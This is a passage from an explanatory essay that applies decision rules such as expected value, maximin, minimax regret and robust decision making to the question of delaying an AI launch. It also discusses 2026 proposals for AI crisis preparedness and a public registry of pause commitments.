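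It is harder to say what people in general want. Haggstrom cites no survey to support his guess about the 1 per cent. A reader who disagreed with him cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the simplest way do not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Falling birth rates and government debt, which commenters also mentioned, are weak evidence, since someone can want few children and still want humanity to survive. Haggstrom's demand for consent does not depend on the answer, because if people do share Bostrom's values, they could say so in a vote.

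Interests also differ among living people. The old and the ill gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

If future people count, the main drawback of waiting is instead that something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity before it can enjoy the benefits of AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk from launching. If the background danger is 1 in 10,000 a year, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.01 percentage points. This is another way of arriving at a value of 10,000 for v. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that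 selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks, so safer methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

### What cautious rules advise

Jones and Bostrom both maximise expected value. Officials who distrust single probabilities may prefer one of the rules for a range. Suppose experts put the risk of launching now between 1 and 20 per cent, and say that a year's research would remove between none and half of it. With v at 40, the two options compare as follows:

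| | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −8 | 3 |
| Wait one year | −9 | 1 |

Maximin expected utility favours launching now. In the worst case, the risk is 20 per cent and the research achieves nothing, so waiting loses a year without improving safety. Raising v to 10,000 does not change this, because waiting is still 1 unit worse in that case. The rule can never favour a delay that might achieve nothing, which may surprise someone who thinks of it as the cautious rule.

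Minimax regret favours waiting because its largest possible regret is smaller. If the risk is 20 per cent and research during the delay would have halved it, waiting saves 4 units and loses 1, so launching now carries a regret of 3. If the delay achieves nothing, the regret from waiting is only 1. Levi's tests also favour waiting. Launching and waiting are each best under some admissible probabilities, but waiting keeps the option of launching later, unless a rival removes that option first.

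Different versions of the precautionary principle give different answers. Gardiner's version does not apply to anyone who cares greatly about AI's potential benefits. Sunstein's version fits a pause timed for when each month of research reduces risk the most, since that gains safety with the least delay. A strong version that required proof of safety would forbid the launch indefinitely. That may be right if only extinction matters, but it would give up every benefit of AI to avoid a risk that researchers might reduce.

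### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for people who cannot agree on probabilities. It belongs to a family of approaches that planners developed in the early and middle 2000s and have used in Dutch flood protection and American defence. Instead of forecasting the future and choosing the best plan for it, they look for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures:

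1. List the policies that someone might adopt.
2. Run each policy through many possible futures, often hundreds, on a computer.
3. Find out which futures make each policy fail.
4. Revise the policies to remove those weaknesses, and test them again.
5. Choose warning signs that would show a dangerous future approaching, and decide in advance what to change if they appear.

Suppose a government can launch an AI system now, in one year or in five. The loss is the number of years of delay plus 40 times the chance of catastrophe at launch.

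| Future | Launch now | Wait one year | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the risk is 1% and halves every year | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| B: the risk is 40% and halves every year | 16 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C: the risk is 40% and never falls | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| D: as B, but a rival launches a system with a 40% risk soon after the first year | 16 | 9 | 17 |

The five-year delay fails in C because research achieves nothing, and in D because the rival does not wait. This suggests a fourth policy of waiting one year, then continuing to wait only while another year would remove more than 2.5 percentage points of risk and no rival is about to launch. Its losses are 1.2, 5, 17 and 9. It does at least as well as either fixed delay in every future, and finding it required no probabilities. However, the government must be able to tell when the risk has stopped falling and when a rival is nearly ready, and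 measuring the risk may be harder than reducing it.

Robust satisficing goes further and uses the futures to choose a policy. People first decide what result would be good enough, and then choose the policy that achieves it in the most futures. Among the three original policies, the choice depends on the largest loss they will accept:

| Largest acceptable loss | Launch now succeeds in | Waiting one year succeeds in | Waiting five years succeeds in |
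|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 future | 1 future | 2 futures |
| 10 | 1 future | 3 futures | 2 futures |
| 16 | 4 futures | 3 futures | 2 futures |

Each policy is the most robust at one of these limits, so the choice of policy can depend entirely on what counts as "good enough", which is a value judgement.

The answer can also depend on which futures the analyst lists. Suppose the limit is 10 and the analyst adds two futures like B in which the risk starts at 80 and 90 per cent. Waiting five years then succeeds in four of the six futures and waiting one year in only three, although the analyst has learned nothing new about AI. Counting futures gives each of them the same weight, so it has the same fault as the principle of insufficient reason.

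A defender can reply that the method is for improving plans and does not require counting futures. The example supports this reply, because the conditional plan beats the fixed delays however the futures are weighted. Compared with launching now, the conditional plan loses at most 1 unit in A and C and gains at least 7 in B and D, so it is better on average if B and D together have a probability above 1 in 8. This last comparison requires a judgment about probability, but only a rough one, which people who disagree about the exact figures may be able to make.

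### Proposals to plan for AI in this way

Two 2026 papers apply robust decision making to AI policy. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for the top few, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Pandemic influenza, for instance, topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

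They collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, seizure of power with AI's help, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations. For each scenario, they then ask what a government would need to be able to do, such as shut down a computing centre, and whether it could do so in time.

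Finally, the team ranks these abilities under several decision rules. One rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, another counts only those that would stop the crisis, and another is based only on the worst cases. Two abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under most rules. If that result held up, a government could start building them before its ministers agreed on how cautious to be. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and it describes the ranking as tentative.

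Their choice of scenarios raises the same objection as the list of futures. They admit that some bias may be unavoidable, and mention an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. Fixing the three features in advance makes the bias easier to see. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the more severe one, and most of their scenarios suit a world in which AI advances quickly. Weighting every scenario equally therefore gives severe and fast-moving crises more influence than someone who expected slow progress would accept.

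Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap* proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in a public registry, promising to take specified actions if specified events occur. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to avoid a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when nobody knew how much was enough. If the companies could see one another's plans, each would have a better idea of whether the others would stop.

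A registry of this kind would have made it harder for a company to drop a pledge to pause, but it might also have discouraged the company from pledging at all. A bond works only if the company would lose more by forfeiting it than by pausing, so a company that expects to earn billions by being first would have to post a very large one.

### Disagreements about facts, values and rules

People who argue about delaying AI often do not say which part of the decision they disagree about. Most of the disputes fit into this table:

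| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe, and how fast can research reduce the risk? | Fact | Tests on existing systems, and forecasts that people can check |
| Would AI lengthen lives or only make people richer? | Fact | Progress in medicine over the next few years |
| Do people not yet born count, and do later years count less? | Value | Public debate and a vote, since no experiment can |
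| Does anyone need the public's consent? | Value | The same |
| Should we pay for a delay that might achieve nothing? | Rule, if people already agree on the facts and values | Comparing what each rule advises in simpler cases |
| Will a company or country keep its promise to pause? | Partly fact, partly a choice that nobody has made yet | Treaties, inspections and penalties |

Haggstrom and Bostrom differ mainly about values. Both take a substantial risk seriously and think superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. The superforecasters and the specialists in the tournament differ about facts. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the most advanced AI systems. Two officials can agree on every fact and value and still choose differently if one follows maximin expected utility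 and the other follows minimax regret.

Whether the difference in values matters depends on how much a delay would cut the risk. If a one-year delay would cut it by more than 2.5 percentage points, expected-value maximisers with v at 40 and at 10,000 should both support the delay. If it would cut the risk by less than 0.01 points, both should oppose it. Between those figures they will disagree, and more evidence about AI will settle the disagreement only if it moves the estimate out of that range.
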